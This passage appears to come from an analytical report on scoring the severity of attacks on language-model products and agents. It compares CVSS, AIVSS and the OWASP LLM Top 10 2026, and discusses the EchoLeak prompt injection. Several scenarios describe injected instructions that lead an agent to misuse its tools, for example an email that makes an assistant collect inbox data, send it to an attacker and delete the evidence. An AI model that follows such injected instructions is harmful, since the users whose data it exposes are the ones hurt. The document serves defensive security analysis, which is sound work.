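Much of the uniformity probably comes from scoring attack techniques without a deployed system. CVSS is meant for a flaw in a particular product, where an analyst can find out what the attacker needs and what the victim loses. The raters had no product to examine, so they had to assume these details. For indirect injection, they assumed a complex attack that needs a user's help and reveals little. EchoLeak was also an indirect injection, but Microsoft and the NVD both rated it as a simple attack that needs no user involvement and causes a High loss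 of confidentiality. Their scores for EchoLeak were at least 1.6 points higher than the raters' score for the technique.

The study also had no comparison group. If somebody scored 56 flaws in public websites, nearly all would presumably also have an Attack Vector of Network, but few people would conclude that CVSS is unsuitable for websites. The metric still separates those flaws from ones that require physical access to a machine. Averaging three raters' scores narrows the spread further, because it pulls one rater's extreme score towards the other two.

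A fairer test would use prompt injections in named products, and some are now available. Prompt injection has its own class in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 CVEs under it, including an October 2026 flaw in the software development platform GitLab. The list is incomplete, since Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a broader class of injection flaws.

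Mansour Bahar and Wazan make a stronger case about what the schemes leave out. They recommend adding attack success rates and harms such as misinformation and biased output. *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, the project page for OWASP's draft scheme AIVSS, similarly faults existing schemes for leaving out adversarial inputs and opaque reasoning.

### Attacks that work only sometimes

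A prompt injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. The closest metric in version 3.1 is Attack Complexity, which can only be Low or High. Changing it from Low to High would lower Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 7.5, and the NVD's from 7.5 to 5.9. An analyst scoring an unreliable attack therefore has to either lower the score by more than 1.5 points or leave it unchanged.

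Version 4.0 makes the choice clearer but hardly more precise. FIRST says that Attack Complexity does not depend on how many attempts an attacker needs. Instead, a new metric called Attack Requirements is set to Present when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control, so the attacker may have to try several times. FIRST's example is a race condition, where an attack works only if two events in a program happen in the right order. An unreliable injection is similar, so an analyst could reasonably choose Present. But an injection that works half the time would get the same value as one that works once in a thousand attempts.

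It would be more sensible to record an injection's success rate beside the base score, with the model version and the number of attempts, than to include it in the score. FIRST intends base metrics to stay constant over time, but a vendor can change the success rate by updating the model, so a fixed score that included last month's rate would be misleading. And as in the earlier example of ten messages, a low success rate offers little protection when an attacker can try again with almost no effort or expense.

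### Harm through content

The summary-only mail assistant shows how awkward CVSS becomes when the damage lies in the text. Suppose an injected message makes a fraudulent invoice look approved. Nobody has stolen anything and the assistant still runs, so the score depends on whether a false summary counts as a loss of integrity. With Scope Unchanged and no user interaction, the possible scores are:

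- Integrity None: 0.0
- Integrity Low: 5.3
- Integrity High: 7.5

The last of these equals the NVD's score for EchoLeak. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's raters chose High for every attack of this general kind that they classed as evasion. HotFlip, which alters a few characters so that a text classifier gives the wrong answer, also scored 7.5. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the classifier is used for, because a wrong answer could let through a phishing email or merely mislabel a film review.

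Harmful content that involves no security breach falls even further outside the scope of CVSS. In *Beyond CVSS*, Barlow (2026) gives the example of a model that produces hateful language on demand. It leaks no data and misuses no tool, so CVSS has nothing to measure. Yet the same output would be far more damaging in the marketing of a children's book than on a company's internal page. FIRST places reputational damage and monetary loss outside the scope of CVSS and leaves organisations to weigh them separately. When a model makes up a date, there is also no attacker, so most of the exploitability metrics are meaningless.

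Barlow would still use CVSS for some attacks on language models. In one example, a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot look up an order without authorisation and return another customer's details. This is an ordinary loss of confidentiality, so an analyst can score it in the usual way. For harmful content, Barlow would instead use a table built around each client's worst outcomes. Intigriti, the bug bounty company that employs Barlow, sells such tables, but the distinction is sound. EchoLeak supports it, because Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the loss of confidentiality was High, which was the central point, and disagreed over details that also divide analysts of ordinary software.

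### Flaws with no patch

CVSS gives little weight to whether a fix exists. In version 3.1, analysts can lower a base score when the vendor has issued a fix or nobody has shown a working exploit. Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak records both, and STAR Labs gives another Copilot flaw with the same vector an adjusted score of 8.1. Without the official fix, that score would be 8.5, so a flaw that nobody can repair would score only 0.4 points more than the same flaw after the vendor has repaired it.

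This is consistent with CVSS as a measure of severity, since a missing patch does not make the stolen mail more sensitive. But it limits what customers can learn from the score. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers presumably had nothing to install to fix EchoLeak.

Customers can rescore a vulnerability to account for their own safeguards. In an example from FIRST, a firm has put a device behind a firewall because it has a flaw with no patch. The firm can change the Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent, which lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.7. A firm that stops its mail assistant from sending anything could lower the rating for confidentiality loss, provided that no other route out remains. A filter that catches only some injections is harder to score. FIRST accepts a tested intrusion-prevention rule as grounds for raising Attack Complexity to High, and a filter is roughly comparable,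 but the rating would be High whether the filter stopped most attempts or nearly all of them.

### How consistently do people score the same flaw?

Disagreements like the one over EchoLeak are common for ordinary software. NIST has published comparisons between its own analysts and VulDB, another organisation that scores flaws. Each comparison covers 40 flaws scored on eight metrics, giving 320 values. The two sides agreed on 200 values (62.5%) in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 04/24/2025* (2025) and on 216 (67.5%) in *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 06/05/2025* (2025). Both results fall in the lowest of NIST's three bands for agreement, so other organisations may match its analysts more closely.

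Small differences in the vector can change a vulnerability's severity rating. For CVE-2025-4755, VulDB recorded Low losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while NIST recorded only the loss of integrity. The other five metrics matched, but VulDB's values give a score of 7.3 (High) and NIST's give 5.3 (Medium). The two also disagreed about Scope for CVE-2024-2145. NIST chose Changed because its analyst saw an attack crossing a security boundary, while VulDB chose Unchanged.

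SSVC's simpler categories do not remove the problem. CISA first recorded EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial", but three days later the entry was "total", according to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

Such disagreements will become harder to see, because many customers will see only the vendor's score for a flaw like EchoLeak. NIST (2026) announced in April that the NVD would no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organisation submitting a CVE had already given one. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up. Users can still request a separate score, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* reports that the NVD will step in when it thinks a score does not fit the flaw.

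### Language models as raters

Companies are considering language models for this work because reports arrive faster than people can assess them. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, most of them about conventional flaws. For each report, the researcher and the vendor had agreed on a full CVSS vector. The best models, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, put 49.58% of the reports in the right severity band. Answering "Medium" every time would have scored 39.17%. Extra training raised one small model to 56.25%, but the team chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

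Most of the wrong ratings were too high. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. Overrating is worse for a security team than random error, because it fills the top of the queue with minor flaws.

Feng and colleagues traced the errors to three habits:

- **Treating possible harm as actual harm.** One report described a flaw that let attackers overwrite files and mentioned what they might do next. The agreed vector had no loss of confidentiality, but every model with a usable answer rated that loss High.
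- **Treating serious harm as a change of Scope.** All eight models got the specification's Microsoft Word example wrong.
- **Assuming the worst when information was missing.** A low score requires evidence that no worse attack exists, and bounty reports seldom provide it.

Some mistakes were arithmetic. Two models gave a score of 9.8 for a vector that works out to 10.0. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's study contains similar errors, with two jailbreaks scored 7.2 although the published vectors work out to 5.8. GPT-4o was a rater in both studies, so the earlier scores may also be too high, despite the human checks.

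The eight models are well behind current ones, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. Feng and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5, with a Python interpreter and the CVSS specification, on four reports. It made no arithmetic errors and got the Word example right, though it may have memorised the answer. But it scored one report too high, about a website that let users change their email address without a password. It gave the flaw 6.1 on the grounds that an attacker could go on to take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. When the researchers reorganised the report to separate observed effects from claimed ones, the score fell to 4.2.

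The human scores for that flaw were even further apart, at 8.1 on Huntr and 3.5 in the NVD. The two sources disagreed on three of the four reports, so a model's "error" may sometimes be a reasonable reading that matches one of them. Feng and colleagues also cite a study by Jafarikhah and colleagues in which GPT-5 matched about 79% of individual metric values across more than 31,000 CVEs. That is higher than VulDB's agreement with NIST, but the flaws were different and the model's training data may have included published scores.

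A company that uses a model for scoring can avoid the arithmetic errors by having the model choose only the vector and using ordinary software to calculate the score. Feng and colleagues also recommend that the tool mark a metric as undetermined when the report doesn't contain enough information to set it, and that a person check any High or Critical rating that depends on a Scope change, a chain of further attacks or missing information. Under that rule, a person would have checked EchoLeak's 9.3 rating.

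## How does a scoring system built for AI agents reach its number?

CVSS scores a flaw, but the harm from an injected instruction also depends on what the agent following it can do. OWASP designed AIVSS to account for this by adding points for the agent's capabilities to a CVSS 4.0 score. In OWASP's example, an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but OWASP would raise it from High to Critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

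In March, Huang (2026) announced the current version of AIVSS, v0.8, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It was published jointly with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Spektion, a security vendor, still listed the version as 0.8 in mid-2026 and described AIVSS as early-stage. No later version seems to have appeared since.

### The ten factors

Assessors give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors.

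| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in test areas or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions, not for actions | Natural-language prompts directly drive tools and planning |
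| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as the user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
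| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, such as one role per tool | Can take on roles or cross between customers' accounts |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompt or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

Six of these are easy to score for the version of the mail assistant that can send mail unasked. It gets 1 each for autonomy and language, probably 0.5 for tools, and 0 each for identity, multi-agent and self-modification. The other four are debatable. A strict assessor might give 0.5 each for context, non-determinism and opacity and 0 for persistence, for a total of 4.0. An assessor who counts the searchable mailbox as long-term memory and gives all four a 1 would get 6.5. The summary-only version would total about 2.

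### From factors to a score

The total goes into two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The first formula adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 to the CVSS score. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if there is a proof of concept (a working exploit or detailed walkthrough), and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP's defaults are 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.0 for the mitigation factor. The severity bands have the same cut-offs as in CVSS.

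For a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 7, the results are:

| Exploit status | Safeguards | Uplift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | None | 4 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.716 | 8.7 (High) |
| Active attacks | None | 4 × 0.7 × 1.00 = 2.8 | 8.8 (High) |
| No known exploit | None | 4 × 0.7 × 0.50 = 1.4 | 7.4 (High) |
| Proof of concept | Partial | 2.716 | 7.2 (High) |
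| Proof of concept | Strong | 2.716 | 5.8 (Medium) |

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but the last result is below 6.0 because the mitigation factor reduces the whole score, not just the uplift. Strong safeguards can reasonably lower a score that much, so the error is probably in OWASP's description rather than the result.

The mitigation factor also caps scores, which OWASP does not mention. A flaw can score at most 6.7, which is Medium, with strong safeguards and at most 8.3, which is below Critical, with partial ones. OWASP is inconsistent about what earns partial credit. Its table includes safeguards that nobody has validated against realistic attacks, but elsewhere the default is no mitigation unless the assessor can demonstrate that safeguards are effective and validated. An untested injection filter could therefore leave a score of 10.0 unchanged or reduce it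 to 8.3.

OWASP says the 0.67 minimum is provisional and reflects consensus among the designers, who plan to check the figure against data from real deployments. It says it set a minimum because safeguards can't be designed in advance for everything agents might do.

### Which rankings change

The effect on rankings is easier to see if the first step is rewritten. Let *a* be the factor sum divided by 10, times the threat multiplier. Before mitigation, the score is

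(1 − *a*) × CVSS + *a* × 10

The final score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, where *a* is the weight on 10. With a factor sum of 7 and a proof of concept, *a* is 0.679, so the CVSS score counts for only about 32%. Two flaws with the same factors and multiplier keep their CVSS order but end up closer together. In this case, CVSS scores of 5.0 and 7.0 become 8.4 and 9.0.

The formula adds the most points to the mildest flaws. OWASP describes an agent's capabilities as a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, but multiplying would add the most to the worst ones. In an agent with a factor sum of 9.5, a trivial flaw with a CVSS score of 1.0 would get 9.3 (Critical). A finding with a CVSS score of 0, meaning no impact at all, would get 9.2, also Critical. Presumably nobody would bother to score such a finding, although OWASP's reporting format accepts a CVSS score of 0.

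The ranking of flaws differs from their CVSS ranking mainly when the flaws are in different agents. Suppose the summary-only mail assistant, with a factor sum of 2, has a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0, and the sending version has one with a score of 5.0. Both flaws have a proof of concept. The first flaw gets 7.6. If the assessor totals the sending version's factors at 6.5, the second gets 8.2 and ranks above the first. At the strict total of 4.0, it gets 6.9 and ranks below. The ranking therefore depends on judgements such as whether a mailbox counts as memory.

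A difference in exploit status can also reverse the CVSS ranking of two flaws in the same agent. With a factor sum of 7, a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and a proof of concept gets 8.4, while one with a CVSS score of 7.0 and no known exploit gets 8.1.

It is also unclear whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. OWASP bases its scale on whether the agent "possesses" a characteristic, but in its worked examples it often scores only the characteristics relevant to one scenario. For an agent with missing logs, OWASP sets the language and context factors to 0 because the defect is in the code, and gets 8.3 (High). If that agent takes natural-language instructions and uses broad context, as most agents in OWASP's other examples do, scoring the agent itself would give 9.2 (Critical).

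### Equal weights and double counting

All ten factors have the same weight, so some very different safeguards can look equally useful. Suppose a mail assistant has a leak with a CVSS score of 6.0 and a proof-of-concept exploit. Requiring the owner to approve every outgoing message lowers autonomy from 1 to 0, and keeping complete logs lowers opacity from 1 to 0. Each change takes about 0.4 points off the score, but approval could stop the leak, while logs mostly help the firm find out afterwards what happened. The factors don't capture this difference, though a careful assessor would also lower the CVSS score if approval were required, since the attack would then need the owner's help.

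Equal weights are common when nobody has data to support unequal ones. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) uses them to compare vendors. It describes them as defensible for a general overview but not for deciding whether to adopt a product, which needs weights suited to the work. Deciding what to repair first is more like deciding whether to adopt a product.

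The factors also overlap. Using a language model tends to raise an agent's scores for language, non-determinism and opacity together. In one of OWASP's examples, an insider corrupts the database that a public relations agent searches for background. The database accounts for full marks on three factors: context, because the agent relies on it; persistence, because the bad data stays there; and self-modification, because OWASP treats retrieval as the agent modifying its own knowledge. Full marks for self-modification are hard to reconcile with OWASP's own scale, which reserves them for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Setting self-modification to 0 would lower the score from 8.9 to 8.4.

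The factors also overlap with CVSS. OWASP tells assessors rating the impact on subsequent systems in CVSS 4.0 to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then count much of that reach again. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scores the risk of add-on skills for agents. To limit double counting, its formula gives less weight to the sensitivity of data and the reversibility of actions, because both often vary with the CVSS impact ratings.

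Sometimes the uplift makes up for harm missing from the CVSS score. In another of OWASP's examples, false data leads a water treatment agent to shut off a city's supply. OWASP's CVSS vector records no damage to any other system, although that is the part of the rating where CVSS 4.0 covers effects on human safety. OWASP then gives full marks for multi-agent interaction because the agent coordinates with physical infrastructure, which isn't made up of agents. The final score of 9.2 seems reasonable for a city without water, but the method counts that harm under multi-agent interaction instead of in the CVSS score.

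### Adding up ranks

The values 0, 0.5 and 1 stand for the ranks "none", "partial" and "full", so adding them has the same problem as adding severity levels. OWASP gives no evidence that a partial characteristic is exactly half as bad as a full one, and using 0.5 rather than another value can change which agent is rated worse.

For example, one agent might have five full factors and five absent ones, while another has one full factor and nine partial ones. If each partial factor counts as 0.5, the totals are 5.0 and 5.5, so the second agent looks riskier. If each counts as 0.25, the second agent's total falls to 3.25 and the first looks riskier.

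OWASP partly acknowledges the problem. It says that AIVSS scores are ordinal, that nobody should average them across findings, and that teams should treat scores within a band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. It also says the decimals reflect the "mathematical rigour" of the calculation. But its warning about ordinal scores covers only how readers use the finished score, which the formula produces by adding and multiplying ranks.

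Following the advice on bands means treating scores of 7.0 and 8.9 as equivalent but 6.9 and 7.0 differently, even though one assessor's opinion about a single factor could account for that 0.1-point difference.

Other schemes use less arithmetic. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) multiplies ranks for likelihood and impact, but uses the product only to look up a category in a table. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool that combines AIVSS with SSVC's decision trees, treats CVSS scores as ranked labels and sorts them into bins. This avoids false precision, but someone still has to choose the cutoffs between bins.

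### Is a proof of concept almost as bad as an attack?

The threat multiplier is almost the same for a flaw with a proof of concept as for one that attackers are exploiting. The two values differ by 0.03, which adds at most 0.3 points to the score and usually about 0.1. OWASP gives two reasons. Attacks on agents are often written in plain language, so an attacker can reuse a published example without compiling any code. Attackers can also use AI to turn a proof of concept, or just a description of a flaw, into a working exploit.

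Both reasons are plausible, but they concern how easy an attack would be and give little indication of whether anyone will attempt one. CISA had recorded no known exploitation of EchoLeak when Microsoft disclosed it, although researchers had shown how the attack worked. A firm deciding what to fix tonight would want to know whether criminals are already using a flaw, and an AIVSS score obscures most of that information.

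The second reason also undermines the value of 0.50 for flaws without a known exploit. If an attacker's AI needs only a description, a publicly described flaw with no known exploit is nearly as exposed as one with a proof of concept, yet its multiplier is lower by almost half. In the example above, this lowers the score from 8.7 to 7.4, a much larger change than the step from a proof of concept to active attacks. OWASP does not explain the 0.50. It might suit a flaw that only the vendor knows about, but OWASP's definition covers any vulnerability with no known exploit.

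The multiplier and the mitigation factor bring some likelihood into an AIVSS score, so it doesn't measure severity alone. OWASP lets assessors report the final number without its inputs, so a customer who sees only "7.2" can't tell whether it describes a moderate flaw in a powerful agent or a severe flaw behind a filter. CVSS vectors, by contrast, show the choices behind a score. AITBM, a competing framework, also criticises AIVSS for having no way to record the assessor's confidence. Although a competitor has reason to look for gaps, the criticism is fair, because so much of the score depends on debatable factors.

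### Scores for the ten core risks

OWASP lists ten core risks for agents and scores one scenario for each. All ten assume a proof of concept and no mitigation.

| Core risk | Scenario | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Injected instructions make an agent with coding tools infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
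| Cascading failures | A message to a customer-facing agent causes errors in the agents behind it | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | An attacker compromises the agent that coordinates the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | An attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Memory and context manipulation | An insider corrupts an agent's background database | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
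| Insecure critical systems interaction | False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | A compromised software library takes over the agent's host | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | Missing logs make an incident impossible to reconstruct | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | An attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate results | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

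In these examples, the AIVSS order is nearly the same as the CVSS order, although OWASP says that amplification can significantly reshuffle the CVSS ranking. The only changes are that cascading failures move ahead of identity impersonation, two risks that tied under CVSS separate slightly, and two others tie after rounding. OWASP says that teams should use the AIVSS order when deciding what to fix.

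The bigger change is that the scores bunch together in the top two bands. CVSS rates three of the ten scenarios Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. Under OWASP's rule that differences within a band don't matter, a team would have to treat the seven Critical scenarios as equal, so it would have less information for ranking the scenarios than with CVSS alone.

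The scores bunch together partly because some factors barely vary. Opacity gets full marks in all ten examples and autonomy in nine, so they raise every score without helping to tell the risks apart. These ratings may be accurate, since most agents act alone and are hard to audit. They could also reflect a halo effect, in which a general impression that something is dangerous raises its rating on every item. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats very high consistency across unrelated dimensions as a warning sign of a halo effect.

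The deepfake example has a different problem, because its factors describe the attacker's agent. OWASP gives the maximum score for tools because this agent can generate voices and video, and for opacity because the attacker intends the deception to go undetected. When the uplift is large, OWASP recommends that organizations limit their own agents, but the victim can't reduce these factors that way.

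Goal manipulation comes last mainly because OWASP picked a mild scenario for it, in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers. Under the same heading, OWASP also describes an email that makes an agent search an inbox for sensitive information, send it to the attacker and delete the evidence. This is essentially the attack on the sending version of the mail assistant. If that attack had a CVSS score of 8.0, the mild scenario's factor sum would raise it to 9.3. The attack's own sum would probably be higher, because the mild scenario gets 0 for tools. The table therefore ranks ten scenarios rather than ten kinds of threat.

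Based on the mild scenario, OWASP advises restricting what the agent can do when the uplift is much larger than the CVSS score, and warns that patching the flaw alone will not materially reduce the AIVSS risk. This is sensible advice for prompt injection, which has no patch, but it is doubtful as a general rule, because a patch that fully closes a flaw removes the attacker's route, however powerful the agent is. The risk appears to remain only because the formula would still give the agent in this scenario 6.3 if the CVSS score fell to 0.

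### What the contributors thought

OWASP also surveyed contributors to the project in December 2025 for their opinions of the ten risks. It doesn't say how many answered or which groups they came from, but the people credited in the document come from universities, government bodies such as NIST, large technology companies and firms that sell AI security products. OWASP reports the results as a rough order, which differs from both the order of its own list and the order of the worked scores.

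| Core risk | Place in OWASP's list | Place by worked score | Contributors' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 1 | 2 | Upper middle |
| Access control violation | 2 | 3 (tied) | Highest |
| Cascading failures | 3 | 5 | Lower |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 4 | 1 | Upper middle |
| Identity impersonation | 5 | 6 | Middle |
| Memory and context manipulation | 6 | 8 | Upper middle |
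| Insecure critical systems interaction | 7 | 7 | Just below highest |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | 8 | 3 (tied) | Middle |
| Untraceability | 9 | 9 | Lower |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 10 | 10 | Just below highest |

Goal manipulation ranks last in two of the orders and near the top of the third. OWASP says its list runs in descending order of "expert-assessed severity", so experts on the same project apparently reached very different conclusions. Some of the difference may come from the cases they had in mind, since a contributor who thinks of a hijacked agent moving money will rank goal manipulation much higher than one who thinks of an assistant giving poor answers.

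The survey's respondents included people who helped write the document, so it is not the "external validation signal" OWASP calls it. Its results also rest entirely on opinion. OWASP says more modestly that the survey is one data point among many and does not replace the scoring method.

OWASP's conclusion that the ten risks are closely connected is also questionable. It is based on the narrow spread of their average ratings, which differed by at most 31% of the available range. Disagreement among respondents would produce the same pattern, because if half of them ranked a risk first and the other half ranked it last, its average would be in the middle. Without the individual answers, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

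OWASP concludes that the survey supports "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", although its own scoring system gives all ten factors the same weight. OWASP reports that contributors thought severity depended mainly on autonomy, limits on authority and connections to real-world systems. If they are right, those factors should count for more than the others.

### Independent tests

The closest thing to an outside test of AIVSS used an earlier version, 0.5. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used it to score 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google system that lets AI agents pay for things for a user. One rater scored all 48 threats, then eight other people, four from universities and four from industry, rated a selection of 25.

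The eight raters chose values for the CVSS metrics and the ten factors without calculating a score, and the researchers worked out the severity band from those choices. The resulting band matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5%. Pairs of raters who assessed the same threat agreed on its band about 92% of the time.

This agreement is encouraging, since the factors look so open to interpretation, but wide bands probably account for part of it. Only 8 of the 48 threats reached the High band in any setting, so raters who differed on several factors could easily land in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true level of agreement could be much lower.

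The raters also had clearer instructions than OWASP provides, and they worked through two practice examples before the real ratings. Aviv and colleagues allowed points for non-determinism only when a language model's decision contributed to the attack, and for self-modification only when the agent could alter its own code, prompt, configuration or policy. OWASP's scoring of the corrupted database would probably have broken the self-modification rule, because it treats retrieval as self-modification. Tighter definitions might therefore improve consistency more than any change to the formula.

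The result can't be carried over directly to version 0.8, because version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum. One threat in the study, in which an attacker corrupts the information an agent uses before a payment is signed, had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5. The old formula gives 7.2 (High), and the new one would give 9.4 (Critical) with the same inputs. One of the ten factors has also changed, from goal-driven planning to a natural-language interface. Scoring the new factor and recalculating the raters' bands would be an easy way to test how consistently people can use the current version.

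Even perfect agreement would not show that the scores are accurate. A system that labelled every flaw Critical would be completely consistent but useless for deciding what to fix. Testing accuracy would mean comparing scores with what happened later, such as whether attackers used the flaws and how much damage they did. There seems to be no published test of this kind for any version of AIVSS. OWASP advises organisations to treat the scores as one input among many, and says they depend on the assessor's qualitative judgements.

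## Why do expert votes and incident records rank threats differently?

Experts vote on what worries them, whereas an incident record counts failures that somebody noticed, reported and classified. In August, OWASP published its Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, a ranking of security risks in products built on large language models, which combined votes and incidents for the first time. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, which is OWASP's category for confabulation and other false output, ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. OWASP attributes the low incident count for prompt injection to good defences. Those defences are probably part of the explanation, but several other explanations fit the published results about as well.

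### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

According to an article by ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to read each record and assign it to a category, and 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The article quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson, as saying that this was the first time in three years of making the list that OWASP had enough data to influence the result.

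In the 2026 OWASP ranking, the expert vote carried 75% of the weight and the incident record 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads as saying that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgement.

It is hard to say whose judgement the vote reflects, because OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds of AI security experts" with contributing to the list, but its announcement doesn't give the number of voters or their employers. Wilson is also an executive at Exabeam, a security vendor. If many voters work for such firms, the vote may rank the attacks those firms' products are meant to stop above errors a model makes without an attacker.

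A systematic error in the classifiers could also move a category several places in the ranking, and ReversingLabs gives no error rate for them. MIT's AI Incident Tracker also sorts reports with a language model, but MIT compared the model's choices with those of human experts. The model agreed with the experts' consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

The order might also have changed if OWASP had been able to classify another 1,075 records. The 6,639 records it did classify would average about 660 per category across ten categories, so the unclassified records would outnumber those in a typical category. If reports of injection tend to be vague, many could be among the unclassified records.

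### Where the vote and the record disagreed

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the new order and each entry's place in the 2025 edition.

| 2026 | 2025 | Threat | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that makes a model follow unintended instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the model needs |
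| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from outside |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data a model learns from or retrieves |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs or exhaust a service |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False output that people or software act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and other hidden text |
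| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the databases that supply a model with background text |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software using a model's output without checking it |

Unbounded consumption rose the furthest, by four places. Help Net Security attributes this to voters, who now take runaway costs more seriously. Misinformation rose two places because of the incident record. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safer. A threat can therefore fall in the ranking while doing more damage.

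Excessive agency rose three places, with support from both the expert vote and the incident records. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the agent security company Zenity calls it the risk on which the two match most clearly. The Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text, and infers that a risk people already knew about has now appeared in practice. That seems right, but the two sources are not fully independent. Voters read about many of the incidents that end up in the databases, so the two would probably match to some extent even if both missed the same problems.

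### What a different weighting would do

A made-up example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose six threats are ordered by a weighted average of each threat's two ranks, with the lowest average first.

| Threat | Vote rank | Record rank | Record counts 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
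| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoning | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Misinformation | 6 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 3.5 | 2.25 |

When the incident record gets 10% of the weight, the order is the same as in the expert vote. At 25%, disclosure overtakes injection and misinformation overtakes poisoning. At 50%, injection and misinformation tie for third place, and at 75%, misinformation is second and injection fifth. Neither source puts disclosure first, but it comes first at any record weight between 20% and 80% because averaging favours threats that both sources rank fairly high.

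OWASP gave the record 25% and injection still came first, so it probably didn't average ranks in this way. For injection to miss the top ten on incidents, OWASP must have had more than ten candidate categories, with injection 11th or lower in the record. Its average rank would then be at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Invicti says the vote and the record fully agree about disclosure. If disclosure had ranked second in both, its average rank would have been 2, and it would have taken first place.

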